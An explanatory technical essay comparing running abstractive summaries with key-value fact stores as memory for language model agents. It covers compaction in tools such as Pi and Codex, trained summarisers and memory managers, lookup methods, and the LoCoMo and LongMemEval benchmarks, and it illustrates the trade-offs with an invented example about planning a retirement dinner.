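# Key-value stores and abstractive summaries as memory for language model agents

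## Why agents compress their context, and two ways to do it

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as writing text. The model reads an instruction, picks an action such as a web search or a terminal command, reads the result, and picks again until it finishes the task. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Each pass through the loop adds text. An agent that works for hours, or helps the same person for months, collects more text than it can keep rereading, so it has to work from something shorter.

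That shorter text is the agent's memory. One common way to make it is to have the model rewrite the whole history as an abstractive summary, a condensed version in its own words, which replaces the original in the prompt (the text the model receives). Another is to have the model write separate facts to a key-value store, a database outside the prompt, and look up the few relevant to each new question.

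### Why not keep everything

A language model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can read at once, including the reply it is writing. The window is measured in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the prompt may fill 922,000. An agent that runs commands and opens web pages can fill even a window that large.

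Cost becomes a problem well before that. The program normally sends the model the entire history at every step. If each step adds *n* tokens, the prompt at step *T* is *nT* tokens long, and the model has processed *nT*(*T* + 1)/2 tokens in total. After 100 steps of 5,000 tokens each, the prompt is 500,000 tokens long, about half the window, and the model has processed some 25 million. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for any prompt above 272,000, so the input alone would cost about $430. A discount for text that the model has already processed reduces this to roughly $50. Some providers have no surcharge for long prompts. Anthropic charges the same per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one, according to *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. The total cost still grows with the square of the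 number of steps.

Answers can also get worse well before the context window is full. This is usually called context rot, which Anthropic's *Context windows* describes as accuracy and recall degrading as the token count grows. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured it with questions about past chats. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 87% right when it read only the chats that held the answer, and 61% when it read the full history of about 115,000 tokens, which fit in its window.

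Agents can also do worse when their history is long. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history, mostly because they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on hard search questions. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 53% of Qwen3.5's runs ended with the agent giving up or offering a wrong answer that its own reasoning marked as doubtful, although none of these runs had reached the limit on length or turns. Prompting the agent to keep searching made almost no difference, but having it summarise its history whenever that reached 32,000 tokens raised accuracy from 35% to 47%. With summaries, the agent also made 58 tool calls per question instead of 22,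 so much of the gain probably comes from searching for longer.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) argues that long tasks fail because they have many steps, rather than because the context is long. If each step succeeds independently with probability *r*, a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *r*<sup>*H*</sup>, so at 99% per step a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. Mittal gave nine models tasks such as keeping a running ledger, sometimes with the full history and sometimes with a shortened one. Success fell faster with the shortened history, where each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about half, compared with about a third with the full history.

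The models were small or old by late 2026 standards and the tasks were synthetic, so I would not lean on the exact figures.

Differences in what the histories contained also help reconcile the two results. The histories of Xia's agents included records of failed searches, which could be removed without harm. In a ledger, each step depends on the balance from earlier steps, so shortening the history may remove the number the agent needs next.

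### Writing before the question arrives

An agent usually writes its memory before it knows what questions it will have to answer from it, so it has to guess what to keep. Someone who condenses a document for a known purpose can safely drop the rest. Anthropic's engineers warn that compaction, which means replacing older context with something shorter so that the agent can continue, may throw out details whose importance "only becomes apparent later". *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) calls compressing without a known question "goal-agnostic" compression. The real test of a memory is whether it can answer hidden questions, meaning questions that nobody had asked when the memory was written.

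Designing an agent's memory involves two independent decisions: what the agent writes and how it reads the memory back. The agent can write unchanged pieces of the original text (verbatim chunks), short self-contained statements that a model draws from the text (fact extraction), or a summary. To read the memory back, it can put all of it in the prompt every time or search for the entries that suit the question (retrieval). Together, these options give six combinations.

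| What the agent writes | Reads all of it every time | Looks up entries for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | The full history in the prompt | Verbatim chunks in a searchable store |
| Extracted facts | A list of facts pasted into the prompt | **A key-value store of facts** |
| Summary | **A single running summary** | Many small summaries in a searchable store |

The two designs in bold differ in both their row and their column. If the store beats the summary on some test, nobody can tell from the score whether the separate facts kept details that the summary lost or the lookup spared the model a lot of irrelevant text. To separate these effects, an experiment has to hold one decision fixed and vary the other. Working systems also combine cells of the table. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads a file of standing notes in full at the start, then searches the project's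 other files, in their original wording, as it needs them.

The distinction is blurry because "summary" describes what the agent wrote and "key-value store" describes how it finds things again. Wu and colleagues treat long-term memory in general as a list of key-value pairs. The search matches the question against the keys, and the model reads the values for the best matches. A value can be a fact, a summary or a whole conversation.

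The key-value stores discussed here hold entries that a person can open and read. They are unrelated to the "KV cache" inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer computes vectors called keys and values for every token and caches them to avoid repeating the work. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes that cache and the model's weights as internal memory, and text records and search indexes as external memory. By that division, the key-value stores here are external.

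### An invented example

In this invented example, Ruth is organising a retirement dinner for her colleague Colin with an agent's help. In March she tells the agent that the dinner will be on 12 June, that she has paid the restaurant a $400 deposit, and that a guest named Amir cannot eat gluten. She and the agent exchange several messages about parking and the wording of the invitation. In April Ruth writes again to move the dinner to 19 June, because Colin's daughter graduates on the 12th.

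Some weeks later, when the agent has only its memory to go on, Ruth asks four questions:

- When is the dinner? (19 June)
- What date did we pick originally? (12 June)
- Why did we move it? (Colin's daughter graduates on 12 June)
- How much was the deposit? ($400)

Any current model would answer all four questions correctly if it could see the conversation. Each needs different information to be kept in memory. Almost any sensible record would keep the current date, but a tidy note-taker would delete the original date as outdated. The reason for the move is useful only if it stays linked to the move, and the deposit is a bare number that Ruth mentioned once. None of the questions is about Amir's gluten restriction, but the agent could not have known that in April, and dropping the restriction would have been a mistake.

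### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

LoCoMo is one of two benchmarks that supply much of the evidence on agent memory. Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024). They had language model agents, each with its own persona and timeline of life events, chat in pairs over many sessions, and human annotators then checked and edited the conversations. The public set has ten conversations and 1,986 questions, according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026). Papers commonly use only 1,540 of the questions. *AMA* (2026) breaks these down into 841 that need one piece of evidence, 282 that combine several, 321 about time and 96 that also call for outside knowledge. The other 446 are adversarial questions, which the conversation does not answer. Leaving them out removes the benchmark's test of whether an agent abstains when its memory does not hold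 the answer.

LongMemEval, from Wu and colleagues, has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant, each with its own history. Human experts wrote the questions and the evidence, which appears in chats about other topics. For instance, a user mentions a 45-minute commute while asking for audiobook suggestions, and the later question is how long the commute takes. Each history comes in a short version (S) and a long one (M), both padded with unrelated chats. The questions cover recall of single details, reasoning across several sessions, reasoning about time, updated information and abstention. A question about Ruth's change of date would test updated information.

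*Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) gives these sizes:

| | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | LongMemEval-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| Sessions per history | 27 | 50 | 502 |
| Tokens per history | 20,079 | 103,137 | 1,019,117 |
| Questions per history | 199 | 1 | 1 |

Other counts differ, presumably in part because models split text into tokens differently. Maharana and colleagues report 16,000 tokens for a LoCoMo conversation, and Wu and colleagues report 115,000 and 1.5 million for the two LongMemEval settings.

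By any of these counts, LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S fit inside a current context window. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) concludes that LongMemEval-S tests context windows more than memory. That is a fair criticism of scores reported on their own, but it matters less when two compressed memories are compared on the same questions, because neither agent can read the full history.

Scoring is the weaker point. LoCoMo's original measure was F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference answer, and *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) still uses it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "19 June", the correct reply "It is now on 19 June" has a precision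 of 2/6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.5. The wrong reply "12 June" also scores 0.5, because its precision and recall are both 1/2.

Many papers therefore use a judge, a second language model that compares the agent's answer with the reference and labels it correct or wrong. Wu and colleagues wrote separate judging instructions for each type of question and found that their judge agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. LoCoMo's usual instructions, reprinted in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026), are looser. They tell the judge to be generous and accept an answer that "touches on the same topic" as the reference.

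The judge's accuracy depends on the answers it grades. *EverMemOS* (2026) reports that its verdicts on 25 LoCoMo answers from a working system matched those of human raters 98% of the time. penfieldlabs gave the judge deliberately wrong but on-topic answers to all 1,540 questions, and it accepted 63% of them. It caught about 89% of wrong names and dates but accepted nearly two-thirds of the vague answers. The audit also found 99 errors in the answer key, or 6.4% of the questions, so a gap of a few points between two systems on LoCoMo means little.

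This leniency towards vague answers affects any comparison of summaries with stored facts. If Ruth's agent had noted only that she paid a deposit, it might reply that she had put some money down to hold the booking. That reply has a decent chance of passing, although it leaves out the one thing she asked for.

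## The single summary: how it is written and rewritten

An agent that relies on a single running summary writes one when its context window is nearly full, continues working, and writes a new one when the window fills again. A long session with a programming agent such as Claude Code or Codex will probably trigger this. Pi, a programming agent from Earendil, is a good example because its documentation covers nearly every step.

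### One compaction in Pi

Pi checks the length of its context after each round of tool calls. Pi's *Compaction Reference* gives the rule for when compaction starts:

context tokens > context window − reserve

The reserve is 16,384 tokens by default, so with a 200,000-token window Pi compacts at about 183,600 tokens. Users can raise the reserve for a model with a very large window, which makes sense if answers get worse long before the window is full. Other programs set the threshold as a percentage of the window. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, compacts when the window is 90% full at the latest, according to *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (2026).

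Pi then keeps the most recent messages word for word, counting back from the newest until it reaches 20,000 tokens, which Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) estimates at 5 to 20 turns. It can cut between messages but never between a tool call and its result.

Pi sends everything older to a language model in a separate request for a summary. The model that writes the summary can be different from the one doing the agent's work. Pi turns the old messages into a labelled transcript so that the model does not try to continue the conversation. To keep the request short, Pi leaves out the agent's reasoning and cuts each tool result to 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words. If an important error is on line 400 of a test log, it will be missing from the request unless the agent mentioned it in a reply.

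Earendil compares a good summary to "a handoff briefing from one shift to the next". The summariser is instructed to include the goal, the user's constraints and preferences, progress so far, key decisions with the reason for each, next steps, and any data needed to continue. Pi's code adds a list of the files the agent has read or changed. The code compiles this list from the tool calls and carries it forward from one compaction to the next, so the list does not depend on the summariser.

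When the agent resumes, its prompt contains the usual instructions, the summary and the recent messages. Pi leaves the old messages in its session file, but the model no longer receives them.

Other agents keep and summarise different parts of the history. Codex keeps all the user's messages word for word and summarises only the agent's replies and the tool outputs, according to both *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* and *Codex CLI Context Management Research*. This seems sensible, since user messages are usually short and the agent cannot recover them by running a tool again. Atlassian's *Agent Context Pruning* describes how Rovo Dev, the company's programming agent, trims bulky tool outputs first and summarises only as a last resort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes how Inspect, the institute's software for testing models, combines summaries with a memory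 tool. If the model has such a tool, Inspect warns it to save what it needs there before the summary replaces the history.

Pi's summary is plain text, so a user can read it and spot a mistake. The compaction service in OpenAI's API instead returns an encrypted item that, according to OpenAI's *Compaction*, is "not intended to be human-interpretable".

### Summaries of summaries

When Pi compacts a second time, it gives the summariser the previous summary along with the newer messages. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, describe the same procedure in the agents they train. It can be written as a recurrence:

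*M*(*t*) = *S*(*M*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*))

Here *M*(*t*) is the summary after compaction *t*, *x*(*t*) is the history that this compaction removes from the prompt, *S* is the summariser, and *M*(0) is empty.

The summariser reads each stretch of the original only once. From then on it works from its own earlier summary, so anything it left out is gone for good. A detail from *x*(1) has been through *t* rewrites by compaction *t*, while a detail from *x*(*t*) has been through one. If a detail survives each rewrite with probability *p*, it survives *k* of them with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* = 0.9, the position after ten compactions is:

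| Stretch of history | Rewrites so far | Chance that a detail is still there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 10 | 35% |
| 4 | 7 | 48% |
| 7 | 4 | 66% |
| 10 (newest) | 1 | 90% |

Averaged over all ten stretches, about 59% of the details remain.

The 35% estimate assumes that rewrites are independent and that every detail is equally likely to survive. Real summarisers are unlikely to behave like that. A detail that has survived several rewrites is probably one that summarisers treat as important, such as the goal, so it will probably survive the next one too. Suppose that half the details survive each rewrite with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.81. The average for a single rewrite is still 0.9, but after ten rewrites 51% of the details remain instead of 35%, and most of those come from the first half. The first rewrite is also likely to lose the most, because it reduces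 a very long transcript to a page or two, whereas later ones mostly copy that page and add to it. The 35% therefore illustrates how losses can compound, but it isn't a forecast.

### Ruth's dinner after two compactions

Suppose that Ruth's agent also handles her other work, and that its window fills at the end of March and again in May. After the March compaction, the summary might contain this:

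> Planning Colin's retirement dinner for 12 June. Restaurant booked, $400 deposit paid. Amir cannot eat gluten. Parking and invitation wording settled.

In April Ruth moves the dinner. The summariser in May works from the March summary and the messages since then, and might write:

> Colin's retirement dinner is on 19 June, moved to avoid his daughter's graduation. Restaurant booked, deposit paid. Amir cannot eat gluten.

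From this summary, the agent can answer two of Ruth's four questions. It can tell her when the dinner is and why they moved it, but not the original date or the size of the deposit. The summariser kept the $400 in one rewrite and dropped it in the next, perhaps because the payment seemed complete. The agent could have worked out the original date if the summariser had happened to write that the daughter graduates "on 12 June".

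An agent that kept Ruth's messages word for word, as Codex does, could have answered all four, because she typed these facts herself. It would have lost the deposit figure if that had come from a booking page the agent opened.

The example also shows the strengths of summaries. The move and the reason for it are in one sentence, so the agent doesn't have to find two separate entries and connect them. The order of events is also clear. When the agent later chooses a menu, Amir's restriction is already in the prompt, whereas with a key-value store something would have to trigger a search for dietary needs. A programming agent benefits similarly from having the goal, the finished steps and the next step in the prompt at every turn.

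### Where running summaries came from

Summarising summaries predates today's agents. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI used it to summarise whole books. Their model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to a single text. Because the summaries form a tree, every passage is rewritten about the same small number of times. A conversation arrives in stretches, so a chain is a more natural choice. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used a chain for long dialogues. After each session, their model combined its old memory with the new session to produce an updated memory. MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues introduced the same year, put a recursive summary of older messages at the front of the prompt and moved the messages themselves to a searchable database.

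These later systems relied on a general-purpose model with a carefully written instruction, as Pi does. The choice of model matters a good deal. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had GLM-4.7-Flash work on 200 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent fixed 49.0% of the bugs with the worst summariser and 55.5% with the best, a difference of 13 bugs, although it compacted only about once per task.

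### Training on the final answer

Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to write better summaries. The model is run on many tasks, and training makes the outputs that led to success more likely. The simplest reward is based on whether the agent got the final answer right.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, trained small models to read a document 5,000 tokens at a time. After each chunk, the model overwrites a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and it answers from the final memory alone. The test questions required combining facts from Wikipedia articles hidden among thousands of irrelevant ones. The 7-billion-parameter model got 81% right on documents of 7,000 tokens and 72% on documents of 3.5 million. The original model, reading as much of the document as its window allowed, fell from 52% to below 2% by 896,000 tokens. Without the training,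 the overwriting method also got much worse as documents grew.

A document of 3.5 million tokens requires about 700 overwrites. If each one kept a detail with probability 0.999, a fact from the first chunk would have a 50% chance of lasting to the end, so this model must have kept the facts it needed more reliably than that. When Yu and colleagues placed the needed facts near the beginning of the document, average accuracy was no lower than with random placement.

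The model could do this because it could see the question while it wrote, which let it ignore nearly everything. An agent preparing for hidden questions cannot do that. In one failure that Yu and colleagues describe, the model left out a fact because it could not yet tell that the fact was relevant. The question asked for the younger brother of a guest star in a particular television episode. The model read that Brian Doyle-Murray is Bill Murray's older brother, but it had not yet learned that Doyle-Murray was in the episode, so it left the fact out of its summary. When it reached the cast list 72 chunks later, the summary no longer contained the answer.

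In another failure, the memory was so full of irrelevant companies that the length limit cut off the entry for Tata Consultancy Services before its headquarters city, Mumbai. Some rewrites later, the model filled the gap with Faridabad, another company's city, and gave that as its answer.

Yu and colleagues also compared the trained memory with a plain search over the original articles. When the untrained 14-billion-parameter model read the eight best matches for each question, it scored 78% on the shortest documents and 65% on the longest. The trained memory scored 80% and 71%. Each length had only 128 questions, so the gap on the longest documents was eight questions.

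Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent to combine its notes and reasoning in one short text, which it rewrites at every turn. They trained it on pairs of questions that it had to research together, then tested it on as many as 16 at once. On 16 questions, it never needed a prompt of much more than 1,000 tokens. It averaged 1.97 correct answers, 3.5 times the 0.57 of a standard model twice its size that kept its full history, though both scores were low. The result on two questions is better evidence that training helps. MEM1 averaged 0.71 correct answers there, while an untrained model of the same size following the same rewriting procedure averaged 0.26.

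SUPO, which Lu and colleagues introduced in October 2025, brings the same idea closer to what Pi does. The agent works normally until its context is 95% full, then writes its own summary and continues, and one reward trains both its actions and its summaries, as *ContextPilot* (2026) describes. Other groups have re-implemented the method as a baseline. When Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way, its accuracy rose from 41% to 58% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, but only from 45.8% to 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Li and colleagues also saw a small gain on SWE-bench Verified, from 59.8% to 61.8%, with the much larger GLM-4.5-Air.

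A weakness of this reward is that it is indirect. An agent may compact three times and make more than a hundred tool calls before it passes or fails, and SUPO gives every part of the run the same credit. Li and colleagues' CompactionRL adds a second model that estimates at each point how likely the agent is to succeed. CompactionRL also gives less credit to text written long before the end. With this method, GLM-4.5-Air fixed 66.4% of the bugs.

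Better summaries explain only part of the gain. Li and colleagues also trained a version of the agent to work from summaries but not to write them. On SWE-bench Verified, this version scored 64.5%, most of the way to the full method's result. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 21.7%, compared with 21.3% for the untrained model and 26.2% for the full method. Summaries grew longer and more detailed when the reward covered them and shorter when it didn't. Z.ai has used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

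*SuffiCE* (2026), a paper on the same problem, calls these jointly trained methods immature because they are hard to get started and generalise poorly.

### Training on the summary itself

A more direct approach is to reward a property of the summary itself. Jiang and colleagues reward summaries that lead the agent to behave as it would have with the full history. After each compaction, their method computes the probability of every word the agent writes, once given the summary and once given the original text, and penalises the difference. Compared with the SUPO-style baseline, this raised accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on BrowseComp-Plus varied by up to four points between runs, so the gain there is uncertain. The same model trained with a window four times as large and no compaction reached 63.8% and 55.5%.

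Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, published in November, took the agent out of the training altogether. SumOne is a separate model of only 2 billion parameters that writes summaries for other agents. Training works like a fill-in-the-blanks exercise:

1. SumOne summarises a stretch of an agent's history.
2. The program divides that history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them.
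3. Another model, which the training never changes, tries to restore the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible text.
4. A judge model scores how much of each block came back and how much of the restored text was true to the original.

SumOne's reward is the average of these scores minus a penalty for length. Computing it doesn't require a human-written reference summary or running the agent on a task. The roughly 5,000 training examples came from web search and programming.

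Zhang and colleagues tested SumOne on DeepSearchQA (a set of web research questions), SWE-bench Verified and LongMemEval-S. In the two agent tests, the agent was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. CoMem, one of the baselines, is also a separate memory model, trained on how the agent behaves afterwards.

| What replaces the older history | DeepSearchQA (F1) | SWE-bench Verified (bugs fixed) | LongMemEval-S (score) |
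|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full history kept) | 0.52 | 63% | 0.77 |
| SumOne's summary | 0.48 | 59% | 0.47 |
| The working agent's own summary | 0.44 | 56% | not tested |
| CoMem's summary | 0.32 | 57% | 0.31 |
| Summary by the same 2B model, untrained | 0.29 | 51% | 0.43 |
| Nothing (older history dropped) | 0.16 | 46% | not tested |

The comparison with the untrained model is the cleanest because both models have the same size and instruction. Training closed most of the gap to full history on DeepSearchQA and about two-thirds of it on SWE-bench Verified. SumOne also did better than the working agent's own summary when Zhang and colleagues switched the agent to GPT-6 Luna, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini 3.7 Flash, although it remained 4 to 8 points behind full history on SWE-bench Verified. Rewarding the model with a judge's overall opinion of each summary produced worse results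 on all three tests than the fill-in-the-blanks reward.

SumOne's summaries lowered the agent's score by four points on the working tasks and by thirty on LongMemEval-S. A programming agent knows what it is trying to do and can reopen a file if the summary left something out, but an agent taking a memory test has neither advantage. SumOne removed about 89% of the text, and scores fell most on the kinds of question that Ruth might ask. It scored 0.36 on questions about time, against 0.80 for the full history, and 0.43 on questions about updated information, against 0.86.

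SumOne's instruction also departs from the usual recurrence. It asks for an entry to add to an append-only memory, though it goes on to ask the model to merge the entry with what is already there. If the model only appended, the memory would follow a different rule:

*M*(*t*) = *M*(*t* − 1) + *S*(*x*(*t*))

Every detail would then go through only one rewrite, so at 0.9 per rewrite the oldest history would be as well preserved as the newest. But the memory would grow with every compaction, and eventually the agent would have to shorten it or read only part of it.

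## The key-value store: how facts are written and found

A key-value store can keep growing because the agent reads only a few entries for each question. The agent therefore doesn't have to shorten a fact from March to make room for one from May. But the model may never write the fact down, may overwrite it by mistake, or may not find it when Ruth asks.

### From conversation to entry

Mem0, memory software from a company of the same name, is the usual point of comparison for systems that store facts. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe its original write path, which runs after each exchange between user and agent:

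1. A language model reads the two new messages, the ten before them and a summary of the whole conversation, and lists the facts worth keeping.
2. For each fact, the program fetches the ten most similar entries already in the store.
3. The model compares the new fact with those entries and chooses an operation. ADD creates an entry, UPDATE adds detail to an existing one, DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts, and NOOP ("no operation") changes nothing.

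The model needs the summary and the earlier messages because people rarely talk in self-contained sentences. If Ruth writes "let's make it the 19th instead", the model needs context to tell what "it" is and which month she means. So Mem0 also keeps a running summary, but uses it only to interpret new messages.

*Uni-Mem* (2026) gives its model similar tools and instructs it to put each new fact in its own record and to preserve names, dates and quantities, the details that Ruth's summary lost in May.

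Each entry also needs a key. Mem0 stores plain sentences and uses an embedding of each one, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, as the key. Other stores use human-readable names. *CALMem* (2026), a design for chat assistants, uses named entries for precise facts, such as the user's preferred programming language, and embeddings for searching past conversations.

### Ruth's dinner as stored facts

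Suppose Ruth's agent uses readable keys made of a subject and a predicate (the attribute the entry records). When Ruth moves the dinner in April, the model extracts two facts from her message. The new date contradicts an entry, so it replaces the old value. The graduation matches nothing in the store, so it becomes a new entry. If Ruth mentions the deposit again, the model should ignore the repetition.

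| Subject | Predicate | Value in March | Value in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin's dinner | date | 12 June | 19 June |
| Colin's dinner | deposit | $400 | $400 |
| Amir | dietary restriction | no gluten | no gluten |
| Colin's daughter | graduation date | (no entry) | 12 June |

The agent can use this store to tell Ruth the current date and the deposit, but not the original date, because the new one replaced it. It will also struggle to say why they moved the dinner. The daughter's graduation is in the store, but nothing connects it to the dinner, and a search for the reason may not find an entry that mentions neither the dinner nor a change of plan. The summary from May could also be used to answer two of the four questions, but it included the reason and not the deposit.

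The extractor could have written an extra entry, such as (Colin's dinner, reason for move, daughter's graduation), but nothing in the subject-predicate format prompts it to.

The original date is easier to save. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, propose a version chain, in which the new value takes over the key and the old one moves to an archive that the program can consult when a question is about the past. Another option is never to overwrite anything. Mem0 switched to this in April 2026 because, according to its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), updates and deletions had sometimes erased information that would have been useful later. The extractor now only adds facts, and Mem0 relies on the search to rank current information above old, according to its documentation.

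| Ruth's question | Replace the old value | Archive the old value | Only add |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is the dinner? | 19 June | 19 June | 19 June, if the search or the model favours the newer entry |
| What date did we pick originally? | Lost | 12 June, if the program checks the archive | 12 June, if the search returns both dates |
| Why did we move it? | Not recorded | By inference from the two 12 June entries | By inference from the two 12 June entries |
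| How much was the deposit? | $400 | $400 | $400 |

Mem0 reports that its score on LongMemEval rose from 67.8 to 94.4 with the new version. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from keeping old values, because the same release also changed the search and began storing facts stated by the agent, such as a booking confirmation. The old version often ignored those facts, and scores on questions about what the assistant had said improved the most, from 46.4 to 98.2.

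An outside comparison also suggests that the old version of Mem0 handled changed facts badly. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested 12 memory systems on several benchmarks. On LongMemEval's questions about updated information, 15.6% of Mem0's answers contained the reference answer word for word, compared with 20.0% for plain embedding search and 44.4% for Zep, which marks outdated facts as invalid but keeps them. All the percentages for these questions are multiples of 1/45, so there were probably 45 questions, which would put Mem0 two answers behind plain search. Zep's lead is less likely to be chance, but Zep differs from Mem0 in much more than how it treats old facts. The scoring method also affects the results. Mem0 reports 79.5 for its old version on questions of this type, with a judge model marking the answers.

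### Training a model to manage the store

In these systems, a general-purpose model follows written instructions. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to extract facts and manage the store. The reward is the word overlap between the agent's and the reference answers, minus a penalty if the store grows beyond a set share of the original text.

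This kind of training makes it hard to tell which decision caused a result, because an early mistake changes the store that every later decision starts from. Yan and colleagues save the store partway through a conversation, replay the next session several times from that point, and compare the results.

The system was trained on two LoCoMo conversations and tested on seven others. With models of the same size, a judge accepted 81% of its answers, against 53% for Mem0 and 62% for Memory-R1, an earlier trained manager. The Mem0 and Memory-R1 figures come from the Memory-R1 paper rather than a rerun, and LoCoMo judges are lenient, so the ranking is probably more informative than the percentages.

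The paper also compared training both parts, which gave an F1 of 49.7, with training only the store manager (45.3) or only the extractor (28.3). Yan and colleagues conclude that extraction is the more fragile step, but these results suggest to me that managing the store is. With an untrained manager, 57% of the evidence needed for the answers was missing from the store, compared with 16% with an untrained extractor. A poor manager can delete good facts, including ones from months earlier.

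### Three ways to look up a fact

Reading takes fewer steps than writing. The program works out what the question is about, finds matching entries, and gives them to a model that writes the answer. It can match entries by embedding, keyword or exact key.

Embedding search ranks entries by how close their embeddings are to the question's. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors *q* and *e*:

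cos(*q*, *e*) = (*q* · *e*) / (|*q*| |*e*|)

A value near 1 means the texts are about nearly the same thing. The program passes the best few matches to the model. *CALMem*, for example, takes the top five and drops any that score below 0.4.

This method handles rewording well. If Ruth asks how much she put down for the restaurant, the question should land near the deposit entry. It often fails when entries differ in only one detail, as versions of the same fact commonly do. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) took 892 real facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for, stored every version, and asked for the current one. On the 468 facts set aside for testing, embedding search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. Every version names the same athlete as the question, so the search has nothing to tell them apart. Taking the newer of the two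 best matches raised the share of questions where the current value came first from 46% to 92.5%. A store that only adds facts therefore needs reliable dates on its entries.

Embedding search also has to pick the right fact from more candidates as the store grows. In a test by Zahn and colleagues with 16,309 facts from Wikipedia, it ranked the right fact first 46% of the time and in the top five 78% of the time.

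Keyword search ranks entries by the words they share with the question, with more weight on rare words. It works well for names, codes and amounts, but it can miss other forms of the same word. In Mem0, the question "what meetings did I attend?" failed to find an entry about "attending a meeting" until the program reduced verbs to a common form. Keyword search is also no better at telling versions apart, and in Murshed's test it ranked an outdated version first 59% of the time. When every later mention used a short form of the name, such as Ebrard for Marcelo Ebrard, keyword search ranked the current value first for 6% of the questions, down from 40%, and embedding search fell from 46% to 11%.

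An exact key avoids these rankings. The key (Colin's dinner, date) leads to one entry, no matter how many other dates the store holds. But the program has to use the same name when it writes the entry and when it looks it up. Zahn and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extract ten facts and found that it used the expected predicate name 70% of the time. It wrote "founded_in" where they expected "founded_year", and "was_born_in" for "birth_place". A lookup under the expected name then finds nothing, and the agent seems to the user to have forgotten the fact. Their remedy is a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of predicate names that the extractor has to use.

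Mismatched names also cause problems at write time. Murshed tested a store that overwrote an entry whenever it recognised the subject's full name. The current value came first 97% of the time when every mention used the full name, but only 17% of the time when later mentions used short names, because the program could no longer match updates to existing entries. Perfect matching would have kept the figure at about 83%, so most of the drop came from failed matching.

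A key can also match when it shouldn't. A dinner can have many guests, but if the agent records Amir under (Colin's dinner, guest) and then records someone else under the same key, the second entry replaces the first. Zahn and colleagues suggest storing a list of values or adding more detail to the key.

Since search methods fail in different ways, many systems combine them. Mem0 now runs an embedding search, a keyword search and a search for the people and things named in the question, then merges the scores.

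### Knowledge Objects

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, argue for exact keys and compare a store built on them directly with a summary. They call each entry a Knowledge Object:

(subject, predicate, object, provenance)

The object is the value, and the provenance records where the fact came from, such as a meeting on a certain date. The program computes the key from the subject and predicate:

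key = SHA-256(normalise(subject) ‖ normalise(predicate))

The symbol ‖ means that the program joins the two texts. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a fixed-length code. The same text always gives the same code, and different texts in practice never share one. An ordinary database can therefore go straight to the entry without comparing it with others.

To answer a question, the system takes three steps:

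1. A small model, Claude Haiku, turns the question into a subject and a predicate. "How much was the deposit?" should become (Colin's dinner, deposit).
2. The program computes the key and fetches the entry, or reports that there isn't one.
3. A larger model, Claude Sonnet, writes the answer from that entry.

The two models read about 900 tokens per question regardless of the store's size, which explains the large savings the paper reports. A missing entry also gives the agent a clear reason to abstain, but the program cannot distinguish a fact that was never stored from one stored under another name.

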